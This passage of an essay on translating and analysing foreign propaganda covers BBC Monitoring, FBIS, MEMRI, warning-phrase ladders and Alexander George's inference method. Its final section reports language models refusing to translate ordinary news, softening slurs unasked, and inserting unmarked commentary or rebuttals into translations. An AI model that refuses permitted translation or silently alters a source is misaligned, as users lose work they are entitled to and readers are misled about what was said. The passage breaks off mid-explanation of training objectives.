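During the war the BBC also had separate publications. In *Tracing Global History through the BBC Monitoring Service*, the historian Alex White lists a daily digest of up to 150,000 words, a Monitoring Report of 4,000 words and occasional working papers on how propaganda was developing. Yet McMaster University Library says the daily reports behind the BBC's later Summary of World Broadcasts often included commentary and evaluation by subject experts. This does not fit well with the service's reputation for reporting words without comment. Where one publication contained both translation and comment, readers had to rely on the marks on the page to tell them apart.

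BBC linguists have rarely seen their role as intelligence, even though they interpreted and selected foreign media for the British government for more than seventy years. BBC Monitoring fully acknowledged and encouraged their analytical work only in about the decade before 2019, by which time it called them monitoring journalists.

The late recognition could have affected the translations. Monitors who thought of themselves purely as translators may have been less tempted to add opinions. But they may also have overlooked, and so failed to mark, the judgements they made when choosing between items or interpreting unclear phrases.

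### Selection at the BBC

White argues that the BBC was "far from a neutral observer". From the start, the service told monitors to concentrate on lies, exaggerations and misinterpretations in enemy broadcasts, because these could help improve British propaganda. It summarised light entertainment briefly and vaguely unless the material had an obvious political meaning. The service chose which stations to cover according to the government's priorities, and in 1961 the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence paid half its costs.

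White also argues that monitors could impose their own assumptions on a broadcast by translating it. This is plausible, but White's essay supports it less well than the point about selection. White cites BBC documents for the instruction about lies, but does not compare a translation with its original to show that an assumption affected it. The instruction might even have made some translations more exact, since a propagandist needs to know precisely what was said to refute a lie. The likelier harm was that readers would think a station less truthful than it was, if monitors passed on its lies and left out its accurate news.

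White cites a 1956 letter to show that the service could drop an item entirely if it seemed "too libellous to produce" in the Summary. Libellous items are often the most abusive, so leaving them out could make a hostile station look more restrained than it was.

FBIS made one-sided selections too, sometimes because a customer had asked for them. Before and during Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959, it compiled two collections for Vice President Nixon. One contained threatening statements and colourful expressions from Khrushchev's speeches of the previous three years, and the other contained his harsher remarks about American policy, President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles. FBIS also gave Nixon's office a loose-leaf binder with the texts of Khrushchev's public statements. Someone who read only the two collections would have found Khrushchev more menacing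 than someone who read the binder. This wasn't deceptive as long as Nixon knew what the collections were for, but if an aide had passed on a few pages without explaining their purpose, the next reader could have thought they were typical of Khrushchev.

### Can accurate translations mislead?

The translation scholar Mona Baker has argued more broadly that accurate translations can mislead. Her *Narratives in and of Translation* (2005) uses "narrative" for the public and personal stories through which people make sense of events. Building such a story means choosing some events and connecting them, so that one appears to cause or excuse another. Two people can agree that a bombing and an assassination both took place but disagree about which was a response to the other. If readers meet the same story often enough, it comes to seem like background knowledge.

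A service can mislead its readers by what it chooses to translate, even if every translation is accurate. Suppose the radio station that threatened Port Varo broadcasts one threat, one offer of talks and forty items about the harvest each week. A service that translates only the threats will publish 52 accurate translations in a year, and its readers will think the station does nothing but threaten people. Comparing those translations with the originals won't reveal the problem.

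Baker's main example is the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), a private organisation in Washington, founded in 1998, that translates Arabic, Persian and Hebrew media and also publishes its own analysis. She builds on a 2002 article by Brian Whitaker of *The Guardian*, which Democracy Now!'s *Selective Memri?* reproduces in part. Whitaker called MEMRI's translations "high-quality" but saw a pattern in the stories it chose, which either reflected badly on Arabs or furthered Israel's political agenda. Baker calls the result "a full-blown programme of demonisation".

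MEMRI describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and said in an email quoted in Arab Media & Society's *Arabsats Get the MEMRI Treatment* that it "does not advocate causes or take sides". Its founder, Yigal Carmon, a former counter-terrorism adviser to an Israeli prime minister, replied to Whitaker the next day. In the part Baker quotes, Carmon said that monitoring the Arab media was too much for one person and that MEMRI had twenty translators doing it. MEMRI's website quoted a stronger defence from a speaker on the BBC, who praised it for offering "no commentary nothing else", only what Saudis had said in their mosques, newspapers and government statements. The speaker took the lack of commentary as evidence of honesty, but Baker thinks that the choice of what to translate can convey a view as commentary does.

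CounterPunch's *A Note on MEMRI and Translations* (2003) retracted an earlier allegation that the translations were questionable and apologised for it, but repeated that MEMRI published selective excerpts out of context. The retraction supports MEMRI's accuracy but doesn't answer Baker, whose argument doesn't depend on errors. She developed the point in *Narratives of terrorism and security* (2010), published in Portuguese as *Narrativas do Terrorismo e da Segurança* (2021), arguing that critics who dispute the accuracy of such programmes make a mistake, because they overlook the subtler ways in which the programmes dehumanise Arabs and Muslims.

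Some researchers still examine the wording. In *Reframing Arabic narratives on Daesh [ISIS] textually through translation*, Hijjo and Almanna study MEMRI's English versions of Arabic editorials about Islamic State. They start from the premise that some translators deliberately undermine a narrative they dislike while translating it. If so, a reader has to check both the selection of texts and the wording of the translations.

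Baker's 2005 article shows how selection can mislead, but it does not measure how far MEMRI's selection did. Its evidence for the pattern is Whitaker's account and the press tributes on MEMRI's website. A stronger test would compare what MEMRI chose with a sample of everything the same newspapers published over several months. Even a clear difference would need interpreting, because monitoring services exist partly to find hostile material. An official responsible for Port Varo's safety reasonably wants to read about the threat before the harvest news, but the selection becomes misleading when readers take it for a fair sample.

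Baker also holds that no one, translators included, can stand outside all narratives. That would include the BBC, FBIS and MEMRI's critics, and Baker accepts that it includes her too. Even so, some selections may mislead more than others. A service can tell its readers how it chooses items and how much it leaves out, and readers can consult a second service with different interests. Whitaker suggested that Arab media companies publish translations of their own, and about a year later an organisation called Arabs Against Discrimination began doing something similar. Its aims included exposing racism in Israeli society, so its choices were not neutral either, but a reader with both sets of translations could see some of what each had left out.

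### The American standard today

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption is something the analyst supposes to frame or support an argument. A judgement is a conclusion drawn from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst has to state it and explain what would change if it were wrong.

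An analyst writing about the Port Varo broadcast might divide it up like this:

| Part of the assessment | Example |
|---|---|
| Underlying information | State radio reported the General Staff as saying that its missiles would burn the harbour if Port Varo admitted one more foreign warship. |
| Assumption | The General Staff approved the wording before the broadcast. |
| Judgement | The General Staff is probably trying to keep the warship away and has not yet decided to attack. |

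Under the directive, "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80%. The analyst should tell the reader that the judgement loses much of its support if the assumption is wrong and a newsreader improvised the threat.

The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including accuracy, completeness and possible bias. GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes a companion standard that sets stricter guidelines for citing publicly available material. Agencies must review their products against the analytic standards, and a later amendment to the directive requires them to train their analysts every year.

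The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised. It said the products, which the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified, fell short of the standards and were not independent of political considerations. A reviewer can look for political bias in the finished English product, but has to go back to the original broadcast to find a mistranslated quotation.

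The directive does not mention translation. It separates information from judgement only once the analyst begins work, after a monitor or a machine has chosen the English words. If a translation changed "will burn" to "could burn", the analyst would enter the weaker threat as underlying information, and could follow every rule in the directive while assessing a statement the General Staff never made. An analyst may note that a quotation comes from a summary or an unchecked translation, since that affects the quality of the source, but the directive does not specifically require it.

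## Why does the exact wording of propaganda matter to an analyst?

An analyst who reads that missiles "will burn" a harbour usually wants to know something the station did not announce, such as whether the General Staff expects the warship to come. The main evidence is the wording, which analysts compare with the station's broadcasts from last month, its broadcasts to other audiences, and the phrases it normally uses but has left out this time. A mistranslated word can make any of these comparisons misleading.

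### Alexander George and the Nazi broadcasts

Alexander George was a wartime FBIS analyst who later worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) reconstructs what his colleagues inferred from German radio and press, and checks their inferences against German records the Allies later obtained.

*Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a CIA memo by an FBIS analyst who had spent two years studying the history and theory of the work, describes George's model as a chain. A government's circumstances shape its leaders' estimates of the situation, which shape what they expect to happen. Their expectations lead to policy intentions, which give the propagandists a goal. The propagandists then choose a technique and write the words. An analyst works backward from the words, asking first what the propagandists wanted to achieve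 and then which intentions, expectations or circumstances would have given them that goal.

Harold Graves illustrated this for Congress in 1944 with an everyday example. If a boy's parents ask who won his fight and he replies that Jimmy didn't fight fair, they know he lost. Graves argued that German stories about enemy atrocities could likewise be a sign that the war was going badly for Germany.

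According to the CIA memo, the inference about the boy is easier to accept than the one about German radio. Everyone knows how boys talk after losing a fight, but a congressman would need to see earlier occasions when German radio had used atrocity stories to draw attention away from a defeat. Both inferences also depend on the wording. If a sister had passed on the boy's answer as "it was a rough fight", the parents could not have worked out who lost.

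The method assumes that propaganda is connected to policy. According to *Propanal*, a history of American propaganda analysis (Terrazas, 2021), George accepted that parts of a message might mislead. But he thought propaganda could not work if it was unrelated to what the leaders were really planning.

The CIA memo uses the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why a government would reveal its plans even when it knows that foreigners are listening. The theory holds that people try to keep their words and actions consistent, so officials who have chosen a course will tend to talk in ways that justify it. One of the memo's examples is how heavily the Soviet government justified itself after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. This is weak support for the claim about hidden plans, because the Soviet government was defending an act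 that was already publicly known.

### Why one word can matter more than a count

FBIS first tried to count and classify the content of propaganda. The political scientist Harold Lasswell was doing the same at the Library of Congress, but FBIS found that his methods simplified too much and took too long for its deadlines. It also gave up a complex coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped develop. One of Lasswell's colleagues later called the FBIS approach "much more intuitive" but credited it with considerable success in anticipating German actions.

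According to the CIA's book review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, this kind of analysis typically involves looking for slight changes in wording, or subtle differences between what a government tells different audiences. The analyst often checks only whether a theme or symbol is present. George preferred this to counting as a basis for inferences, but he criticised the wartime analysts for not counting in some cases where it would have helped.

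This preference makes the analyst more dependent on the translator. In a count of 2,000 broadcasts, a few careless word choices will mostly cancel out, unless all the translators make the same one. But if an argument depends on a single phrase that a station has used for the first time in years, a translator who replaces it with something more ordinary removes the evidence.

### How often were the analysts right?

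George compared the German section's inferences with captured documents, particularly the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. He concluded that 81% of the inferences were accurate, a high figure for people working mainly from what an enemy chose to broadcast.

However, the figure includes only the inferences that George could score, which excludes any that the German records did not address. It also gives easy and hard inferences the same weight. George was scoring the work of former colleagues, and a 1988 CIA memo reported no known comparable published study of the FBIS analysts who had covered other countries. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), an article that preceded the book, George set out to codify the methods of inference that had succeeded, but a future analyst would also want to know how often the same methods had failed.

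The best-known inference in the book is British. It concerned the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany later fired at London. In 1943 German propaganda was promising retaliation against Britain, and the Allies needed to know whether this was a bluff. The British analysts reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nazi propagandists would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power. A bluff aimed at the British cost little, but Germans who had been waiting for revenge would be bitter if none came.
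2. The propagandists were promising Germans that retaliation was on its way, so Germany really did have some sort of new weapon.
3. Goebbels would be careful not to make the promise too long before he could keep it. The analysts allowed him three months at most.
4. Counting forward from the promises therefore gave the latest date by which German leaders expected to use the weapon.

The result was an estimate of when German leaders expected the weapon to be ready. The weapon could still be late, and the first flying bombs did not reach London until June 1944. But the estimate was still valuable to people planning Britain's defences.

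A translator could have spoiled the argument at several points. If "we will retaliate" had become "we may retaliate", step 2 would have failed because there would have been no promise to explain. A wrong source line would have been just as damaging, because the first step applies only to what Germans were hearing. An analyst who mistook a broadcast to Britain for a domestic one would have treated an ordinary bluff as proof of a weapon.

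The American analysts did less well on the V-weapons, and in 1942 they also missed signs that the Nazis were worried about North Africa. Nobody had told them about Operation Torch, the Allied landing planned there, or asked them to look for German concern about the region. They kept looking for signs that the Germans feared an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. The translations may have been perfect, but an accurate text doesn't help much if the analyst is reading it to answer a different question.

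Analysts can sometimes learn from the absence of a familiar phrase. FBIS published its first analytic report on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. As Mercado recounts, the analysts wrote that Tokyo radio had become more hostile and its comments on the United States more bitter and frequent. They also noticed that it "makes no peace appeals", though it had made them in earlier periods of tension. The analysts warned of growing belligerence but did not predict an attack. The absence of appeals was informative only because translators had included them before and would have included any in the latest broadcasts.

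### A ladder of warnings

Governments often repeat the same few phrases when they warn each other, and analysts can rank these phrases by how serious they are. Translating them is difficult because a phrase's rank depends on how the government has used it before, and the phrase may sound more or less alarming than it is.

Between 1958 and 1971, China's Foreign Ministry issued 495 "serious warnings" over alleged American intrusions, and China did not retaliate after any of them. When the ministry issued the 496th, accusing an American plane of entering Chinese airspace, an analyst could safely assume that nothing would follow. Someone who had never seen the earlier warnings would have taken the phrase "serious warning" to mean that a war was starting.

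When China was warning Vietnam in December 1978, FBIS researchers checked their files and found that the warnings contained threatening statements China had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Two months later Chinese troops entered Vietnam. According to the CIA memo, it would not have been rash to expect this from the wording.

If a translator in 1978 had thought the rare statements meant much the same as the routine ones and had written "serious warning" for both, the dictionary might have supported that choice. But an analyst who looked up the phrase would have found hundreds of earlier uses, none followed by military action, and would have treated the new warning as routine.

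An invented example shows how large the error can be. The station that threatened Port Varo has two standard formulas, and FBIS has recorded what followed each one.

| Formula in the broadcasts | Times used before | Times followed by shelling |
|---|---|---|
| "The General Staff gravely warns" | 60 | 0 |
| "The General Staff will not answer for the consequences" | 2 | 2 |
| Both formulas translated as "The General Staff issues a stern warning" | 62 | 2 |

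The General Staff now announces that it will not answer for the consequences. With a careful translation, an analyst can see that shelling followed both earlier uses of this phrase. Two cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but they are enough reason to alert someone immediately. If the translation merges the phrase with other stern warnings, the analyst sees only a type of warning that shelling has followed about 3% of the time.

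Translating one formula in two different ways causes the opposite problem, because the government seems to have hardened or softened its position when it has only repeated itself. Translators are usually taught to vary their words for the sake of good English, but here that is a mistake unless the source varies too.

How serious a warning is also depends on who issues it. Hans Speier, who ran the wartime German section, required analysts to classify commentary by its level of authority, which they could do only if the translation identified the speaker correctly.

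Translators may also fail to notice that a phrase is a signal. Myron Rush, another FBIS analyst, argued that Soviet leaders used the press to send lower officials messages that only part of the audience could fully understand. A translator outside that group sees a clumsy phrase and wants to improve it. It is safer to keep the clumsy wording and explain it in a marked note.

To use phrases in this way, analysts need a long and complete record of them. FBIS kept files of key themes and leaders' statements, and the memo's author wanted help explaining to the rest of FBIS why they were worth the cost of maintaining. The editors' habit of sending briefs without stock phrases made these files less complete.

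The Chinese cases are more useful as illustrations of the method than as evidence that it works. The author, who was arguing for more propaganda analysis, picked them years later, knowing how each had turned out. A proper test would need every occasion on which China used the more threatening statements, including any that led to nothing.

### Did mistranslation cause these crises?

In some of the most famous international crises that people blame on translators, the translation was accurate or somebody else made the mistake.

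An Iranian report that described the British election of 2010 as a bloodbath contained a real mistake, probably made in Iran. Some voters had complained that they could not cast their ballots before the polls closed at 10 p.m. When the report arrived the next day, Chris Greenway and his colleagues at BBC Monitoring first wondered whether their own staff had mistranslated the Persian. Greenway told IWM that they also considered whether the Iranians had misunderstood events or were exaggerating, as they sometimes did. He thought of the old meaning of "shambles", a slaughterhouse, only after considering these explanations.

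If he was right, the Persian translation of the British report was wrong and the BBC's English was correct. An analyst who took every word of Iranian propaganda to be deliberate would have been misled by "bloodbath", and could easily have inferred that Tehran had begun a campaign to discredit British elections.

In 1956, Khrushchev told Western diplomats, "We will bury you." Michael Leventhal, who founded an AI project for Malian languages, points out that the English is an exact translation of the Russian *My vas pokhoronim*, so the argument is about what Khrushchev meant. Khrushchev had just said, "Whether you like it or not, history is on our side." Leventhal takes this to suggest that "you" meant the capitalist system, which Khrushchev expected communism to outlast. The *Communist Manifesto* had made a similar claim a century earlier, when it called the workers capitalism's gravediggers.

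Leventhal suggests that an interpreter might instead have used diplomatic language and predicted that time would show "which system proves more resilient". This might have calmed the audience, but it would have been a worse translation. It removes the insult, so an official reading it would not have known that the Soviet leader talked to ambassadors that way. A monitor could have kept the line about burial and the sentence about history, and added a marked note on the Marxist background.

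So the translation was literal and correct, and the harm came from quoting the remark without the sentence before it. It is hard to establish how much harm this did. Leventhal writes that the remark helped set the stage for the Cuban Missile Crisis, but offers no evidence, and the crisis came six years later.

The most serious accusation against a translator concerns the Japanese word *mokusatsu*. On 26 July 1945 the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender. Two days later the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word combines the characters for "silence" and "kill". It usually means to ignore something with contempt, but some have argued that Suzuki only meant to withhold comment. English translations described Japan as ignoring the declaration, and American newspapers reported a rejection.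 According to a popular story, a translator's mistake led to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

The rest of Suzuki's answer makes this hard to believe, because he also said that the government saw nothing of great value in the declaration and that Japan would press on with the war. Nobody reading that would have taken *mokusatsu* for a polite request for time. The American order to use the atomic bomb was dated 25 July, the day before the declaration. President Truman could have withdrawn the order if Japan had accepted, so the reply did matter, but a gentler translation of one word would not have turned it into an acceptance. "Ignore" was a reasonable translation, though people later blamed it. "Reject" was slightly stronger than the word itself but not much stronger than the whole answer.

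Martin Esslin, a Hungarian-born monitor who later became the BBC's head of radio drama, recalled wartime fears at the BBC of an imminent German invasion of Spain and Portugal. Webb's *BBC Monitoring in Wartime* cites the scare to show that monitoring was fallible and that translation always carried a risk of misunderstanding, but it does not identify the words that caused the alarm. The translation may have been wrong or too literal, or someone may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a good one.

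An official would need different remedies for these cases. Checking the BBC's English against the Persian would have shown that the Iranians had reported a bloodbath. Checking "We will bury you" against the Russian would also have confirmed the translation. To understand Khrushchev and Suzuki, the reader needed the surrounding sentences.

### Do analysts read too much into propaganda?

Governments often choose their words with less care than the discussion so far has assumed. A phrase may change because a new editor has taken over or a newsreader was in a hurry. An analyst who looks for meaning in every change will therefore read meaning into some that have none.

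In the early 1950s, the CIA's own Office of Current Intelligence made this objection to FBIS. It wanted propaganda analysts to draw conclusions only about the nature and direction of the propaganda itself. Anything beyond that was "dangerous" and "hazardous", in the words Terrazas quotes. Under this rule, an analyst could report that Peking had stepped up its attacks on the United States, but not conclude that China was preparing to fight.

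George himself recognised that a government planning a surprise attack may decide not to prepare its public for it, because the preparation would give the plan away. An analyst who hears nothing unusual therefore can't conclude that no attack is coming. George thought the method could still help after an attack, when policymakers need to know what the enemy hopes to gain from it. He concluded only that propaganda analysis could support certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could be improved.

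The method also depends on how tightly a government controls its media. A new phrase probably has a reason behind it when the same few officials approve every commentary, but it may only reflect one person's taste when editors have more freedom. FBIS faced this problem in the 1980s, as Mikhail Gorbachev loosened the rules for the Soviet press. The aim in the CIA memo was to work out the new rules before drawing conclusions from what appeared in print.

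The memo also shows how difficult it is to argue with an analyst who sees a pattern. Its author says that conclusions that seemed obvious to FBIS so often failed to persuade readers because they did not share the analysts' assumptions about context. That may be true, but the readers might also have been right that the evidence was thin. The author also suggests that only certain people have the turn of mind to see these contexts. If so, others can't easily check what those people see, except by waiting to find out whether they were right.

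On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea, FBIS analysts concluded that there were at least 100,000 of them, and possibly several times more. They based this entirely on the very unusual propaganda campaign in the Chinese media. Other intelligence organisations were reporting about 18,000 "volunteers". The FBIS estimate was much closer to the truth, but the analysts could not have made it under the rule that the Office of Current Intelligence wanted.

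Other claims of success are less convincing. CIA reviewers reexamined old broadcasts and decided that analysts could have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc, perhaps several weeks ahead. But the reviewers already knew about the break, so they could pick out the broadcasts that pointed to it and ignore those that pointed elsewhere, which an analyst at the time could not have done.

The same goes for clues other than words. In the early hours of 24 October 1956, Budapest radio began to play unscheduled recordings of chamber music. According to Webb, BBC monitors realised at once that something dramatic was happening in the city and that the authorities had lost control. They were right, because a protest had turned into an armed uprising overnight. On most nights, an unscheduled record means that a tape has broken or a speaker is late, but the monitors knew there had been a massive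 demonstration the day before.

A RAND study recommended keeping propaganda analysts separate from political analysts so that their findings would be independent. Analysts who have already seen a secret report of an invasion plan may read signs of the invasion into every editorial. But the analysts who missed the German worries about North Africa did so because nobody had told them where to look. FBIS dealt with the problem by warning readers of its analyses that the reports had not been coordinated with other offices, and that inferences drawn only from propaganda should be tested "against other evidence before being accepted".

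Overreading makes translation errors more dangerous. A casual reader will probably overlook a translator's slip, but an analyst trained to look for small changes in wording may treat it as a signal from a foreign government and base a forecast on a word the government never used. An analyst who found a warning phrase that had not appeared for sixteen years would have had good reason to ask the bureau to listen again.

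## What do language models change when they translate hostile text, and why?

A language model can fail to preserve the wording an analyst needs in at least five ways. It may refuse to translate the text, soften it, insert commentary, sharpen it (make it more alarming than the source), or give the same passage different meanings in different runs. Refusal and much of the softening and commentary probably come from training on values. Sharpening is more likely to come from the model's tendency to produce natural-sounding text and from the text it was trained on. The differences between runs come from the way a model selects words. A remedy for one of these causes may not fix the others.

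### What the GDELT Project reported

Kalev Leetaru, who has studied the FBIS and BBC archives, founded the GDELT Project, which collects and translates news from around the world. In the project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, he described three problems with language models as translators. They often refused to translate mainstream news articles because the story conflicted with the values of the company that made the model. They also changed the tone, turning "Biden" into "US President Biden" and "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on Biden look neutral. Sometimes they made far larger changes, such as rewriting Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

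The third problem was that models added commentary to the translation. Suppose a Russian government statement amounts to "Russia will remain in Ukraine until it has removed all of the Nazis." A model might translate that sentence and then add that the claim is false and serves to justify an unprovoked invasion. Unless the addition is marked as the model's own, a reader would think that Moscow had admitted its justification was false, and analysts could waste time on the supposed admission. A BBC monitor could have avoided this confusion by putting the same point in a marked note.

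These are early observations without published counts. Leetaru offered the "Nazis" sentence as an illustration of what a model might write, and did not print any of the Kremlin statements or their translations. So readers can't tell how often a model reversed a statement, or whether it did so because it misread the original.

The post is undated and doesn't name a model. It comes just after several posts about SeamlessM4T, a translation model that Meta released in August 2023, in Leetaru's list of posts, so it probably dates from late August or September of that year. Other GDELT posts from those weeks report tests of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Google's PaLM. Leetaru may have had these models in mind.

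A day later, Leetaru's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, published by the GDELT Project, listed the subjects that models most often refused to translate, including Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's and LGBTQ+ issues, and discrimination. It too gave no counts. If the pattern was real, a newsroom relying on such a model would have lost reports of discrimination as well as hateful text, because both contain the same words.

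Some of this has improved. The GDELT Project's *A Major Breakthrough In Translation Scalability* describes how the project used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate nearly a million television broadcasts. The project found no missing text and no measurable hallucination (content invented by the model) when it used suitable prompts. Price (2026) reports in *Great News From GDELT Project* that it had finished the whole television archive by January 2026.

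The account of the Gemini work doesn't mention refusals, changes of tone or commentary. About 10% of attempts failed, and the project detected these failures by looking for missing time codes. A refusal would also lack time codes, so some of the failures could have been refusals.

### Why a model refuses

Refusals can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. In one test, the GDELT Project's *More Experiments With LLM Translation* gave PaLM a harmless Chinese news item about a girl who had cut off a customer's hair in a beauty salon. PaLM withheld its output as a content violation in 6 of 11 attempts. The text was the same every time, so something else must have varied between attempts.

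The technical record of one blocked attempt lists 241 tokens of output, the word fragments that models write in, but no text and no charge. PaLM had therefore probably written a translation, which a filter then held back. If so, the model itself had not refused, and changing the filter would have been enough to release the translation.

In other cases the model itself has learned to decline. *Safety Tax* (2025) gives an extreme example from a reasoning model that researchers had trained on a collection of refusals. When a user asked for the Spanish version of an English swear word, the model's entire reasoning was "I should not answer this question!" It then offered to suggest more respectful things to say in Spanish, as if the user wanted to insult someone.

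A comparison in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, is better evidence about the cause. The researchers wanted to find abusive posts in 17 languages by translating them into English first, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general assistant, refused to translate some of them. They then trained the same underlying model further on translation examples, and the refusal rate fell in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the refused posts in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated every post in the sample.

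Both versions of Llama share the same underlying network, so the refusals depended on the later training, not on the basic design of language models. The retrained model still wasn't better for every purpose, because its translations made abuse harder to detect in some languages with little training data.

Dedicated translation systems also tend to translate text that assistants refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a team that needed harmful requests in other languages to train a model to refuse them. Language models often refused to translate these requests, so the team used Google's conventional translation service for all of them.

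Models also refuse to translate text for reasons other than hostile content. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the output of eight general models in the 2024 WMT contest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially sensitive to possible harm and copyright. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large also refused material that wasn't ordinary language, such as web addresses, emoji and computer code. Two other models sometimes returned nothing instead of explaining their refusal. An operator might mistake an empty result for a technical fault and submit the text again.

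### Softening without being asked

A model can soften a text without being asked to. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 English sentences from the web that contained slurs, vulgar terms and other slang. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, without instructions about tone. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample without knowing which sentences were paraphrases.

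The model turned most of the derogatory sentences into informal or even polite ones. In one example, it replaced a homophobic slur with "individual" and left the rest of the question mostly unchanged. It refused only 232 of about 70,000 requests, so a service that counted refusals would have missed nearly all the softening.

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the effect to values training. That is plausible, but they didn't test a version of GPT-4o-mini without this training. A model might also produce milder words because most of the edited prose in its training data is mild.

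Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, come closer to separating these explanations. They asked four open models to polish English messages, then measured how well a trained classifier could still rank the messages by hostility. As a control, they translated the same messages into German and back with Marian, a family of dedicated translation models. The round trip changed 21% of the words but kept at least 89% of each social signal they measured, including hostility. When polishing, Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the words and kept only 42% of the hostility signal.

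Rewording a message therefore doesn't have to remove its hostility. The polishing models removed features such as swear words and repeated exclamation marks, and they removed the most from the most hostile messages. But a user who asks for polish is partly asking for more polite wording, so Llama may have been following the request. A request to translate doesn't imply this, and neither of these studies tested a general assistant on translation.

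There is also evidence that translation systems preserve hostility fairly well. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, concludes that its own systems and the others it tested reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. However, its test flags translations that are more toxic than the original, so it would not flag one that turned "lackeys" into "authorities".

A preference for clarity can explain some softening without any appeal to values. A foreign reader might not know what "Bidenomics" means, so an editor who cared only about clarity could also have written "President Biden's economic policies". But the clearer phrase removes a political label that a hostile speaker may have chosen on purpose.

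### Why comments get into the translation

People often want an assistant to explain its answers. If the request is to translate a single ambiguous word, a good answer may offer two translations and say when to use each. Briakou and colleagues found that short passages without enough context were the main trigger for added commentary. In 83% of the outputs with commentary, the model had offered several translations, usually with notes on when each would fit. Telling a model to output only the translation worked "quite well" against such commentary, although it might not prevent refusals.

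This kind of comment is easy to recognise, and an analyst may find it useful. The rebuttal in the "Nazis" example is harder to spot because it reads like the next sentence of the speech. It probably has a different cause too. Developers don't want an assistant to repeat false claims as fact, so training may reward a model for correcting users who make them. A model that treats a document the same way will insert a correction into its translation of the Russian government's statement.

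No experiment described here has tested that explanation. A researcher could have a model translate a false political claim and an equally false but uncontroversial one, such as a wrong date for a bridge's opening. If the model corrected only the political claim, training on sensitive topics would be the likelier cause.

### One Dutch sentence, two translations

Models can also make a text more alarming than its source. After the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* wrote about Leventhal's Malian-language project, RobotsMali, he asked ChatGPT to translate a scan of the article into French. In the French version, more and more French people were being arrested in Mali on suspicion of spying. The journalist blamed the translation, because she had written *meermaals*, which means "several times". Google Translate gave the French for "on several occasions".

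According to Leventhal, Mali arrested only one French citizen on such a charge in 2025, so even the Dutch original was questionable. But ChatGPT turned a number of arrests into a rising trend, and it changed other parts of the passage too.

| Dutch | ChatGPT's French | Google Translate's French |
|---|---|---|
| *neutrale* ("neutral", of the French language) | "neutral", in quotation marks | "neutrality", without quotation marks |
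| *plotsklaps* ("suddenly") | Left out | *brutalement* ("brutally" or "abruptly") |
| *opgedoekt* ("disbanded", of a French military mission) | *partie* ("has left") | *dissoute* ("dissolved") |
| *meermaals* ("several times") | *de plus en plus* ("more and more") | *à plusieurs reprises* ("on several occasions") |

ChatGPT's translation was harsher than the Dutch in some places and milder in others. It exaggerated the arrests, and its quotation marks cast doubt on the neutrality of French, but it also dropped "suddenly" and made the end of the military mission sound like an ordinary departure. Values training does not obviously explain this mixture. Google Translate stayed closer to the Dutch overall, though *brutalement* may be stronger than the original.

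Leventhal's first explanation is the model's training text. French news reports on politics and security constantly use *de plus en plus* ("more and more"), often to suggest growing tension. A language model selects each phrase based on how probable it is given the source and the surrounding words. *Meermaals* on its own suggests "on several occasions", but nearby words such as "junta", "espionage" and "arrested" may make *de plus en plus* more likely. Once the model has produced *de*, the rest of the stock phrase is likely to follow.

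ChatGPT stayed closer to the Dutch when it translated into English. Leventhal suggests that English has fewer stock phrases that could fit here, and that assistants get more and better human feedback in English. These guesses are reasonable, but they concern a single sentence, and he did not measure the probabilities or report how often ChatGPT made the same choice when asked again.

### What training rewards

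Leventhal's second explanation concerns the goals of training. The developers of a translation model give it many texts with human translations, called references, and adjust the model to make those references as probable as possible:

> Choose θ to maximise Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.
- xᵢ is one source text, such as a Dutch sentence, and yᵢ is its reference translation in French.
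- P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model gives to the reference after reading the source.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the pairs. Taking the logarithm, log, makes the calculation easier without changing which θ is best.

The probabilities of all possible translations add up to 1, so if a model gives 60% to "more and more" when the reference has "several times", it has at most 40% left for the reference. The pair's score, using natural logarithms, is then at most −0.92, compared with −0.11 if the reference had 90%. Training therefore pushes the model away from the wrong phrase, even if it sounds good.

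An assistant's developers give it further training towards a different goal:

> Choose θ to maximise E[r(x, y)], where the model draws y from P(y | x; θ)

- x is now the user's whole request, including the text to translate.
- y is an answer that the model itself has produced.
- r(x, y) is a score that predicts how much people would like that answer.
- E is the average over many requests and answers.

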